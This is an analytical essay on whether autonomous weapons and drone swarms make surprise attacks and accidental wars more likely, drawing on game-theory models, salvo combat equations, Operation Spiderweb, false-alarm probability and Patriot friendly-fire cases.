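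Schelling shows that a side can benefit from giving up its ability to surprise an enemy, even a dangerous one. Suppose that, in his basic model, one side has a 60% chance of attacking for no good reason and the other has a 20% chance. The safer side will attack in the hope of achieving surprise. The more dangerous side can foresee this and attacks too, so both score 0. If the safer side clearly could not achieve surprise, it would gain nothing by attacking. Both would then choose to wait, and the safer side could expect a score of 0.08, which is low but better than the 0 from certain war.

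Talk can help too, even though either side can lie. In another of Baliga and Sjöström's models, each side sends a friendly or a tough message before deciding whether to attack. The governments most reluctant to attack send the friendly message, and so do aggressors, who want to catch their rivals off guard. The governments in between are peaceful but easily frightened into attacking. They send the tough message because it lets them find out what the rival will do and match it. Two reluctant governments that exchange friendly messages can then hold back, because each knows the other is not one of the easily frightened governments and only the rare aggressor remains a threat. But this fails if every peaceful government would lose little by attacking. If autonomous weapons put all governments in that position, there may be none reluctant enough to trust a friendly message.

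A binding treaty would remove the fear of attack. In the same survey, if a mediator proposes an equal split of the territory, one possible outcome is that every government signs, since all of them prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be difficult to make binding. Altmann proposes checking stored records after each attack, which could expose a violation, but too late to reassure a government that expects to be attacked soon.

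### When more weapons deter and when they provoke

Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, find that when attacks start from fear, whether arming both sides more heavily makes matters worse depends on whom the extra weapons hurt most.

In this model, two groups repeatedly decide whether to attack each other. Let V be the value of lasting peace to each group, F the value of launching a surprise attack, W the value of a war in which both attack at once, and S the value of a war that begins with the other side's surprise attack. If both sides know exactly what peace is worth, it can last if F is no greater than V. In that case, adding weapons on both sides always helps preserve peace, because it makes war worse even for the attacker.

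Now suppose each side has a slightly different estimate of what peace is worth, so neither can be certain what the other will do. If the sides are equally armed, peace now lasts only if F + (W − S) is less than V. The new term, W − S, is what a side saves by attacking at the same time as its enemy instead of waiting to be attacked.

For example, let V be 10. With few weapons, F might be 8, W 5 and S 4. F + W − S is then 9, which is less than V, so peace holds. Now suppose both sides acquire weapons that are devastating to whoever is hit first, and F falls to 7, W to 3 and S to −2. War is now worse even for a side that strikes first, but F + W − S has risen to 12 and peace fails. With nuclear arsenals, F, W and S might all be close to −50. Striking first would then barely reduce a side's losses, and peace is secure. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that semi-automatic guns in African civil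 wars may be an example of weapons that make attack more likely.

They also find that unequal forces can be safer than equal ones under this kind of uncertainty, because a much stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and a much weaker side gains little by launching one. The weaker side still needs enough weapons to make attacking it unprofitable. The finding counts against the assumption that stability would return if a rival built a matching swarm.

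Autonomous weapons could either provoke an attack or deter one. If a swarm is mainly good at destroying an enemy swarm on the ground, it lowers S far more than F or W, and it provokes. If each side scatters thousands of cheap drones so that no first strike can find them all, the side that is hit first can still fight almost as well as if it had attacked, so W − S stays small and the drones are more likely to deter.

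## What a first strike gains in fighting between autonomous forces

Whether drones can deter a surprise attack depends largely on how many would survive it. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, devised a simple way to estimate how many warships armed with missiles would survive an attack. His method also works for drones, with some adjustments.

### The salvo model

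Warships with guns wore each other down gradually, but missiles arrive together in a salvo, which can disable a whole fleet before it replies. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, calculates the losses from one salvo like this:

units lost = (attackers × accurate shots each − defenders × interceptions each) ÷ hits needed to disable one unit

An accurate shot is one that will hit unless the defenders stop it. Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the size of the force.

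Suppose two sides have ten units each. Every unit fires three accurate shots and can intercept two incoming shots, and one hit disables it. The side that strikes first fires 30 shots. The defenders intercept 20, and the other ten disable all ten defenders, leaving none to fire back.

If each side spreads the same firepower over forty smaller units, each unit fires 0.75 shots and intercepts 0.5 on average. The first striker still fires 30 shots and ten get through, but they disable only ten of the forty units. The other thirty fire back 22.5 shots, of which the first striker intercepts 20, so it loses 2.5 units.

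| Each side's force | Victim loses in the first strike | First striker loses to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units, 3 shots and 2 interceptions each | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Same, but 4 hits to disable a unit | 2.5 of 10 | 0.6 of 10 |
| Same as the first row, but 3 interceptions each | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 40 units, 0.75 shots and 0.5 interceptions each | 10 of 40 | 2.5 of 40 |
| Same 40 units, but the victim's defences are half ready | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

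Striking first gives an advantage when the enemy's firepower is concentrated in a few units, because each hit then removes a large part of its force. Dispersal reduces this advantage, as armour does, by increasing the number of hits the whole force can take.

The first striker still has an advantage despite dispersal. If the two forces of forty kept taking turns to fire, the first striker's second salvo would leave the victim with about 17 units and its third would destroy the rest. But dispersal gives the victim time and the means to retaliate. The thirty units that survive the first salvo could attack ports or power stations instead of the enemy's drones, and a government that expected this might decide not to strike at all.

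Surprise can cancel much of the benefit of dispersal. Hughes adds a multiplier to the model for how alert the defenders are. If the 40 defenders are only half ready, they stop 10 shots instead of 20 and lose 20 units, and the survivors fire too few shots to get through the attacker's defences. Scattered units may also be too far apart to protect each other. The attacker could then aim all 30 shots at 20 of them and destroy all 20.

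Hughes illustrates the value of striking first with the aircraft carrier battles of 1942, when one carrier's aircraft could typically disable one enemy carrier. If three carriers faced two and struck first, they would disable both. If the two struck first, only one of the three would be left. Hughes calls a situation unstable when the weaker side can win by striking first. This differs from crisis stability, but such a situation gives both sides a reason to strike quickly.

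*A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995) finds that instability arises as firepower grows relative to the ability to survive it, and that having more ships is the most consistent advantage. If one fleet's ships are twice as good as the other's in firepower, defence and toughness, the other fleet can match it with twice as many ships. According to Wills (2022), worries about whether US warships can survive attack have led some people to question the navy's preference for fewer, larger ships.

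In *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire*, the management scientist Michael Armstrong (2013) estimates how much firing first is worth. In one example, a fleet of four ships fights a fleet of five. Each ship fires four shots, intercepts two and can take three hits. If both fleets fire at once, the smaller one loses all four ships. If it fires first, it loses only 1.33. One such ship firing first is worth 1.74 firing second. Armstrong also applied the model to the Battle of the Coral Sea in 1942 and found that attacking first would have helped the Americans more than an extra carrier would have. But if either fleet is too weak to get through the other's defences, the order of fire makes no difference.

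These calculations are better for showing what matters than for predicting who would win. Hughes cites a thesis by Thomas Beall, a naval officer who reproduced past battles with simple equations after entering which ships had fought, when they opened fire and how often they hit. Hughes argues that without those facts, even a very detailed model could not have predicted the results. Nobody has the equivalent facts for a battle between two large autonomous forces, because no such battle has taken place.

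### Why swarms might favour the attacker

Altmann and Sauer argue that low cost, fewer casualties and swarming together create an incentive to attack first, though they expect none of these to change military decisions much on its own. Swarming matters most because swarms are hard to defend against. They can attack from many directions at once and keep attacking after losing some drones.

In Hughes's model, the defenders stop every accurate shot until they reach their limit, and every shot after that hits. A defence that can stop 90 drones would stop 90% of an attack by 100 but only 45% of an attack by 200. Cheap drones make it easier for attackers to exceed the limit. Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a single cheap drone would pose little threat to an F-35 stealth fighter, but hundreds of them might overwhelm even China's coastal defences. Drones could also jam or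 destroy radars to clear the way for bombers and missiles.

Small drones have short ranges and carry little explosive, and the smallest carry a few hundred grams at most. But larger aircraft can carry them close to their targets, as US fighters did in a 2016 test with 103 Perdix micro-drones. Altmann and Sauer point out that even a small charge could do serious damage if it hit a political leader, a military commander or a sensitive piece of equipment. A strike on the people who give orders might also delay retaliation, which would increase the advantage of striking first.

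Autonomy makes jamming, a common defence, less useful. Jammers stop a remotely piloted drone by cutting its link to the pilot, but a drone that needs no pilot, like those Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, has no link to cut. Defenders have to shoot these drones down, catch them in nets or confuse their sensors, all of which require equipment in the right place.

### Why swarms might favour the defender

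A force of cheap drones, scattered among warehouses and trucks, could look much more like the forty units than the ten. *Salvo Combat With Area Fire* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an earlier model in which truck-mounted missile launchers have no active defences and can survive few hits, but are partly hidden. Ships must fire at the area where they think the launchers are, so they waste many of their shots.

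A side that loses drones can also replace them faster than it can train new pilots. And if drones can find and attack targets on their own, destroying their headquarters will not necessarily stop them, so an attacker gains less by striking command posts. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, writes that such weapons are designed for use when communications are poor or have failed. But their own commanders may then be unable to call them off. In one of Leys's scenarios, American submersibles that have lost contact with their commanders sink a Chinese cruiser after a ceasefire.

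Like Lin-Greenberg, Leys thinks replacing crews with machines could make some crises "more likely but less dangerous". He contrasts the outcry when Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a US Navy underwater drone that December.

The argument from cheapness has limits. Leys expects the autonomous weapons that could threaten an advanced military to be complicated, unlike the cheap drones that can dive at anything that moves. If they are also expensive, states will buy fewer of them, and their forces will be closer to the ten-unit case. Even cheap drones are concentrated while they travel, so one hit on a truck carrying 36 drones can destroy all of them. Such a truck resembles the missiles with many warheads that worried Cold War planners, although it is much easier to hide than a silo.

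Defences may improve too. Johnson suggests that swarms could form a wall against incoming missiles. Altmann and Sauer list lasers, microwaves, nets and trained birds among possible countermeasures to small drones, but consider the outcome of this contest uncertain. The carrier war offers a hopeful precedent. In 1942, 13 of the 23 carriers that fought in the four big battles were put out of action. By 1944, American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become so effective that Hughes had to add a separate term for defence to make his equations fit.

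On the night of 13–14 May 2026, Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles at Ukraine, by President Zelenskyy's count, and killed 27 people. If Ukraine had stopped nine out of ten of the drones, more than 150 would still have got through. Interception rates from this war are a poor guide to a first strike in peacetime. Ukrainian crews expect attacks and have had years of practice, while a country that believed itself at peace might have few defences switched on.

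### Operation Spiderweb

The best-documented surprise attack with small drones is Operation Spiderweb. On 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russia's long-range bombers on the ground, targeting five airbases, including Belaya in Siberia, about 4,300 km from Ukraine.

Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the SBU, told journalists that planning began in November 2023, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported. The SBU hid drones under the roofs of prefabricated wooden houses, with solar panels and batteries inside to keep the drones charged. Maliuk said his agents had to bribe Russian customs officers. Hired drivers, who by most accounts did not know what they were carrying, trucked the houses to places near the bases. One truck stopped about 7 km from Belaya. The roofs then opened by remote control and the drones flew out.

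The SBU says it used 117 drones. Each had a pilot, who had studied a model of the terrain and had a particular aircraft to attack. Each drone carried one charge to pierce the aircraft's skin and another to explode inside. The pilots aimed for fuel tanks, missile mounts, and electronics that Russia would struggle to replace.

*Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes, reports that the control software could fly a drone along a preset route and send data to a distant pilot over the mobile phone network. Pilots probably took over near the targets. According to the SBU, some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route to a designated target. These drones were semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because people had selected the individual aircraft to be attacked. Fully autonomous drones would not have needed 117 pilots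 or a phone network that Russia could have switched off, so a similar raid with them could be larger and harder to stop.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Ukrainian officials first said that the drones had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed 12 of them. The Security Service of Ukraine's anniversary statement, *June 1, 2025*, counts all 41 as destroyed. Janes compared videos with satellite images and counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. Two US officials told Reuters that about 20 were hit and ten destroyed. Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* credits Janes with confirming 22 aircraft "heavily damaged or destroyed", but that total includes the eight that Janes lists only as possibly damaged.

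Twelve is therefore the best-supported figure for aircraft destroyed. Janes identified seven as Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four as Tu-22M3 bombers and one as a transport plane. Ukraine also claims to have hit the newer Tu-160 bomber, but the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* finds no evidence in images or video that any were destroyed. It also cites a very uncertain estimate that 52 Tu-95MS remained in service in May, so Russia may have lost about one in seven of them.

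The SBU used about ten drones for every aircraft it destroyed. That is still very cheap at the prices usually quoted, a few hundred to a couple of thousand dollars a drone. But the raid failed completely at one of the five bases, Ukrainka, because the truck's cargo exploded on the way, and all the confirmed losses were at two others, Belaya and Olenya.

Russia's defence ministry called the raid a terrorist attack. It said its forces had repelled the drones in three regions but admitted that aircraft had caught fire in two others. Later that week, Russia launched hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles at Ukraine in what it described as retaliation, although Ukraine had also attacked the bridge to Crimea since the raid. At least three people died in Kyiv. Russia also moved many of its bombers to more remote bases.

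Russia did not respond to the raid with nuclear weapons, even though its 2024 policy allows it to consider doing so after attacks on military infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response. Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response within a local conventional war. One raid is limited evidence for that conclusion, and this one could not have disarmed Russia. According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), only about 200 of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads are at bomber bases, and the rest are on missiles.

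### From a wartime raid to a peacetime first strike

Spiderweb is good evidence that cheap drones launched from nearby can destroy valuable aircraft parked in the open at known airfields. The raid surprised Russia even after more than three years of war, and a country at peace might be easier to catch off guard. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* argues that the most significant thing about the raid was "the fact that it could happen at all". General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, suggested that Americans might ask what they would do if attacked the same way.

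But the targets were large Soviet-designed bombers rather than drones. Russia no longer makes these types, and they were standing at a handful of bases, so they were much closer to the ten-unit force than to the forty-unit one. The raid is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the victim's main weapons were small, hidden and easy to replace.

It also shows that a very successful strike can have little effect on the war. Russia increased its air attacks on Ukraine during June 2025 because it still had plenty of drones, missiles and other bombers. The number of aircraft destroyed can therefore be a misleading measure of first-strike advantage.

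Ukraine's decision to launch the raid is even weaker evidence of whether governments would start a war in this way. Ukraine was already at war, so it had no peaceful settlement to lose and was suffering most of the harm and expense of war.

The operation took 18 months to prepare, and a government that fears an attack within days cannot smuggle drones across a border in time. It would have to put them in place before the crisis, so this method is better suited to a preventive attack, such as Israel's on Iran later that June, which also used smuggled drones. Drones already hidden in a rival's country could still make a later crisis more dangerous. If the rival's police found one truck, the government that had sent it would expect to lose the others and would have to decide quickly whether to use them.

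## How machine speed cuts the time to check a warning

A government that expects to lose its hidden drones within hours faces a simple form of use-or-lose pressure. Between two armed forces, the pressure builds in stages. First, each side acquires weapons that can quickly destroy much of what the other has. Then the time between the first sign of an attack and its arrival becomes shorter than the time needed to check the sign and decide what to do. Governments that foresee this have to decide before a crisis how they will respond, and every option makes a mistaken war more likely.

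### From fast weapons to early fire

Cold War leaders usually had some time to check a warning. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses best guesses from the 1980s for how long leaders would have to decide whether to launch before enemy warheads landed. A US president would have about 20 minutes if the missiles came from silos in Russia, but only about three if they came from a submarine. Russian leaders facing a submarine attack would have almost no time. Resolving an ambiguous sensor alert took between one and six minutes on average, so a submarine attack could leave too little time to check decades before AI became a concern.

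New boost-glide missiles are not much faster than ballistic missiles, but they can steer around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them late. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, expects them to cut the usual 15 to 30 minutes for a decision to less than ten. Two swarms at close range would leave only seconds to decide. Altmann and Sauer think people could take part only where a few seconds' delay in communication, or a few minutes' thought, would not mean defeat.

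In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, Iranian crews tried to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones circling overhead could find and destroy them. Singer cites a military analysis that called the result a "90-second war", repeated over several months. The case shows how fast forces can be found and destroyed, but very little about how a government at peace would respond, because Iran was already being bombed and had little reason to hold its fire.

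A government that expects to have too little time to check a warning has three main options. It can launch on warning, which saves its weapons but means acting on an alarm that nobody has fully checked. It can pre-delegate the decision so that no one has to wait for the leader, but the officers or software making it will have less information about the crisis. Or it can attack before any alarm sounds, which requires no warning. Horowitz describes how fear of losing a conventional war at machine speed could push nuclear powers towards the first two options. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, expects the states least sure of their second-strike capability, such as China, North Korea and Pakistan, to be the most tempted to automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with its Perimeter system.

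Singer doubts that any leader would let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. He argues that politicians do not give up the most important decision of their lives, and that dictators are even less inclined to share it. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. His argument is persuasive about nuclear launch, but it doesn't cover conventional weapons. Navies have long let guns fire at incoming missiles without human approval.

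AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose a missile takes 12 minutes to arrive, and the defender needs three minutes to detect it, four to verify the warning and six to decide, a total of 13. If software detects the launch in one minute instead of three, the total falls to 11, and the leader can decide before the missile arrives. Horowitz makes this argument and adds that a less hurried leader is more likely to think carefully. But faster detection helps only if there is something to detect early, and small drones that transmit no radio signals may give no sign until they are close.

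Autonomy does not make weapons fly faster, so the defender's warning time depends much more on where the drones start than on how quickly their software picks a target. A small drone travelling at 150 km/h needs 40 minutes to cover 100 km, but less than three minutes to cover 7 km, the distance at which Ukraine released its drones near the Belaya airbase. Time pressure should be greatest where rival forces are already mixed together, for instance in a narrow sea.

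### How sure a leader must be before firing

Suppose an alarm sounds and a leader must fire now or wait. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real. If she fires and the alarm is false, she starts a needless war, a loss of C. If she waits and the alarm is real, the enemy destroys forces she could have used, leaving her worse off by L than if she had fired. On average, she loses (1 − p) × C by firing and p × L by waiting, so firing looks better once p exceeds C ÷ (C + L).

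| Loss from waiting (L) compared with cost of a needless war (C) | Firing looks better once the chance of a real attack exceeds |
|---|---|
| One ninth as large | 90% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Nine times as large | 10% |
| Nineteen times as large | 5% |

Ellsberg (1960) worked out this threshold in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* and called it the "critical risk". His main point was that deterrence can fail even when both sides would much rather have peace than win a war they had started. If one side's forces are very vulnerable, being struck first is much worse for it than striking first, so L is large and the threshold falls. A government might then reasonably attack in response to the ambiguous signals that every warning system occasionally produces.

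Ellsberg applied this to a proposal to put unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could easily destroy the missiles, so they would add little to American retaliation, but they would add a lot to an American first strike. Soviet leaders would then have more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an attack, and both changes would push them towards striking first. A large swarm parked in the open near a rival's border would have much the same effect. Submarines and mobile missiles have the opposite effect, because they can retaliate without making a first strike much more effective. If being hit first is no worse than hitting first, L is zero, and a government should wait even when certain that an attack is coming.

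That is also why uncrewed forces might wait longer before firing than crewed ones. A commander who waits too long may lose a drone rather than a ship and everyone aboard. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports a proposal by Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses for "tactical patience", in which an uncrewed vehicle would move closer to a suspected threat to identify it properly, at the risk of taking the first hit. In the formula, L is small and the threshold is high. I expect this to work for a patrol drone but to fail for a swarm that carries most of a country's striking power, because waiting too long could then mean losing the whole force.

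### Why the same alarm is more convincing in a crisis

The value of p depends on both the quality of the sensor and how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of periods without one, and that in calm times the chance of an attack in any period is 1 in 10,000. A million periods would include 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms in the other 999,900 periods. Of roughly 1,100 alarms, 99 would be real, or 9%.

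If the chance of an attack in each period is 5% during a crisis, a million such periods would contain 50,000 attacks. The sensor would detect 49,500 of them and raise 950 false alarms, so about 98% of its alarms would be real.

The sensor is equally accurate in calm times and in the crisis, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 (99% divided by 0.1%) in both. Before the alarm, those odds are about 1 to 10,000 in calm times and 1 to 19 in the crisis. A leader whose threshold is 50% would therefore ignore an alarm in calm times but fire on one in the crisis. If L were more than 19 times C, her threshold would be below 5%, and she would attack in the crisis without any alarm.

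Having time to check a warning makes a large difference. Suppose a second sensor, as accurate as the first and with independent errors, looks at the same patch of sky and detects nothing.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | If a second sensor then detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (calm) | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
| 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 5% (crisis) | 98% | 34% |

With a 50% threshold for firing, the leader in a crisis fires if she has time to check only one sensor but holds back if she has time to check two. American officers in 1979 and Soviet officers in 1983 had the minutes they needed to recognise false alarms.

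Trusting an alarm more in a crisis is rational if the 5% estimate of the chance of attack is right, but nobody can derive that number from a record of past nuclear attacks. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that, with so little evidence, such estimates may be "fuzzy". If the true chance of attack were 0.1% and a frightened government put it at 5%, the government would be 98% sure an alarm was real when it should have been only 50% sure.

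Cold War procedures included some of this reasoning. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, whom Barrett and colleagues quote, the North American command that watches for missile attacks (NORAD) in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Any two of these were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a bad enough crisis, intelligence would already point towards an attack, so one faulty sensor could complete a high-confidence warning. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it.

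Between 1977 and 1983, ambiguous signals led American officers to confer between 43 and 255 times a year, though no more than two cases a year went to the next level of alert. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that under a policy of launch on warning, a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. The estimate assumes that leaders would follow the policy, but they might still refuse to fire. Barrett and colleagues found no historical case that showed how likely leaders would be to refuse in a crisis, so they gave every probability from 0 to 100% equal weight.

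Governments also choose whether to risk more missed attacks or more false alarms. Johnson writes that China, fearing a disarming American strike, has prioritized not missing a real attack. If a more sensitive setting detected 99.9% of attacks but gave false alarms 1% of the time, an alarm in the crisis would be real 84% of the time instead of 98%.

Spoofing, which means feeding a sensor false signals, affects the calculation in a similar way. If spoofing raises the false alarm rate to 5%, an alarm during the crisis is real only 51% of the time. A government that doesn't know about the spoofing will still put the chance at 98%. One that does know should demand more evidence, but it also has to worry that the enemy can hide a real attack. If the sensor detects only half of all attacks, the chance that an attack is under way when no alarm has sounded rises from about 0.05% to 2.6%.

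The spoofer could also be a third party. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, discusses the Cold War idea of a "catalytic" war, which an outsider sets off between two others. The outsider would do best to wait for a crisis, because hardly anyone would believe the same fake signal in calm times. AI-based warning systems may be easier to fool, and Horowitz adds that developers must train them on simulated attacks because they lack real ones. These systems can also make mistakes when no one is trying to deceive them. Johnson recalls a demonstration by Arati Prabhakar, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, in which an algorithm mistook a baby's toothbrush for a baseball bat.

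### Fighting that nobody ordered

In a flash war, opposing automated systems start fighting before any leader has decided to attack. In Altmann and Sauer's scenario, two swarms are close together when a glint of sunlight makes one side's software fire. The other swarm detects real rockets and fires back. Both governments soon have recordings of the other side shooting, and neither may be able to tell quickly who started it.

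Even a very good sensor will make mistakes if it checks often enough. If a swarm's software checks for an attack once a second and is wrong one time in 1,000, it will give a false alarm about every 17 minutes. American forces were on heightened alert for 30 days during the Cuban missile crisis. The swarm would need an error rate of about one in 2.6 million to average only one false alarm in that time.

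Engineers can reduce the rate of false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, requiring two in a row would produce a false alarm about every 12 days, and requiring three would produce one about every 32 years. But a glint that triggers a false alarm in one second may well trigger another in the next, so the improvement would be smaller. Each extra check also takes a second, and a programmer who fears losing the whole swarm may be unwilling to wait that long.

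Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody can test an encounter between rival autonomous weapons beforehand or foresee every outcome. Each side can practise only against its own software. Singer thinks the first direct clash between military AI systems will therefore probably happen in a real confrontation.

Financial markets have already had accidents of this kind. On 6 May 2010, a trader used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' algorithms bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to end the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm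 for flash crash* (2010).

An automatic circuit breaker helped stop the fall. The exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Buyers returned and prices began to recover, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51. An official advisory committee later judged that the pause had worked well but might be too short if important news broke at the same time, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

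Altmann and Sauer point out, as does Johnson, that an exchange can impose a pause on everyone who trades there, while no authority above states can do the same. Military circuit breakers would therefore have to rely on agreement or each side's own restraint. Pausing is also much riskier in combat, because a swarm that stops for five seconds may be destroyed, while a trading program that does so misses a few sales. Some weapons could not stop even if both governments wanted them to. Moffett writes that the drones Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 were completely beyond their operators' control.

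The comparison with markets exaggerates the danger in one respect. Trading programs are meant to trade with each other all day, but rival swarms do not attack each other until one of them meets a condition for firing. A flash war can begin without anyone ordering it, but only if a government has already set that condition and decided that no person needs to approve the shot.

The fighting might also stop by itself, because swarms can run out of ammunition within minutes. Leaders then have to decide whether to continue. If only drones have been lost, they might stop there, since Lin-Greenberg found that governments often don't retaliate for such losses. Stopping would be much harder if the swarms had sunk a crewed ship or if the losing side believed the exchange was the start of a planned attack.

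### When the human check fails

A weapon can attack the wrong target even when a person is able to stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, although it had operators who could stop it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes both cases. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, led the Army's later study of how to keep its operators vigilant.

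On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. According to Brookings, the battery also received no signal identifying the jet as friendly, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

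Commanders then tried to add a second check by keeping the system in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made them ready. Soon afterwards, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile at the predicted point, homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

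Brookings relays a different account from the Center for Naval Analyses, in which the operator approved the system's recommendation to fire without checking the information himself. Hawley's account is more detailed, and he studied the incidents for the Army. In both accounts, a human safeguard failed.

The Patriot crews also had a version of the calm-time problem. They had deployed expecting heavy missile attacks, but in the first 30 days there were nine ballistic missile attacks that they might have had to counter and 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. A system as good as the sensor described above would detect all nine attacks but also raise about 41 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in five would be real. The crews had learned to expect missiles and trust the system, so they were prepared for most alarms to be real.

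Horowitz cites experiments on automation bias by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people monitored a system either alone or with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. People with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. Someone who reviews an alarm this way doesn't serve as a second sensor with independent errors. If the reviewer simply accepts the machine's answer, the check takes time without changing the 98% in the crisis example.

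Hawley thinks people are very bad at supervising automation. A general who asked for his help described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He warned about these problems in a 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

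A more recent case suggests that people can be slow to stop a mistake even after they learn of it. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift did not know that the ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft was malfunctioning. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer in charge did not order a cease-fire until almost five minutes after the first report of firing. If two swarms could destroy each other in seconds, an order that took this long would come too late to stop them.

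People also make these mistakes when machines play little part. In March 2026, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E jets over Kuwait. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter with a pilot aboard was probably responsible. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published a few days after the incident, had reported that suspicion fell mainly on a Patriot missile. A fair comparison would therefore set the machine's error rate against a tired crew's, and the machine's might sometimes be lower.

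After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This supports Horowitz's view that militaries dislike weapons they can't control. Removing that authority was also risky, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, and Hawley thinks the Army was lucky that no more missiles came. By about 2020, according to Brookings, Army rules required a person to decide on every shot at an aircraft, but crews still usually left the system in automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. The rule on aircraft would not necessarily have saved the Tornado, because the system had classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

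### How fear of an accident could lead to a deliberate attack

A leader who fears a flash war may decide to attack first, even though a flash war is not itself pre-emption, because being hit first is just as harmful if the enemy's software launches the attack by mistake.

Suppose L is four times C, so that attacking looks better once the chance of being hit first exceeds 20%. A leader who sees a 15% chance that her rival will attack on purpose will wait. If she also sees a separate 10% chance that the rival's swarm will attack by mistake, the combined chance is 23.5%, and she has reason to strike. Her rival can make the same calculation about her swarm. A telephone call can't settle the matter, because a leader can honestly promise not to attack without knowing how his own software will behave in an untested situation.

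She has safer options, such as pulling her drones back until neither swarm can reach the other in seconds, or ordering them to fire only after they are hit. Striking first would turn a possible accident into a certain war. It makes sense only if being hit first would be much worse than fighting a war she had started, so the fear of accidents is most dangerous when forces are already easy to destroy. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), Schelling called for nuclear forces that could survive an attack and so would not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" whenever the warning lights flashed.

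## Autonomous conventional weapons and the safety of nuclear forces

For most of the nuclear age, only other nuclear weapons seriously threatened nuclear forces, but conventional weapons may now do so as well. Drones could follow the trucks that carry and launch nuclear missiles, undersea vehicles could trail missile submarines, and swarms could destroy the radars and command posts that a country needs to order retaliation. These machines would need autonomy because they would have to work in large numbers, often out of contact with their operators, deep in enemy territory or under water.

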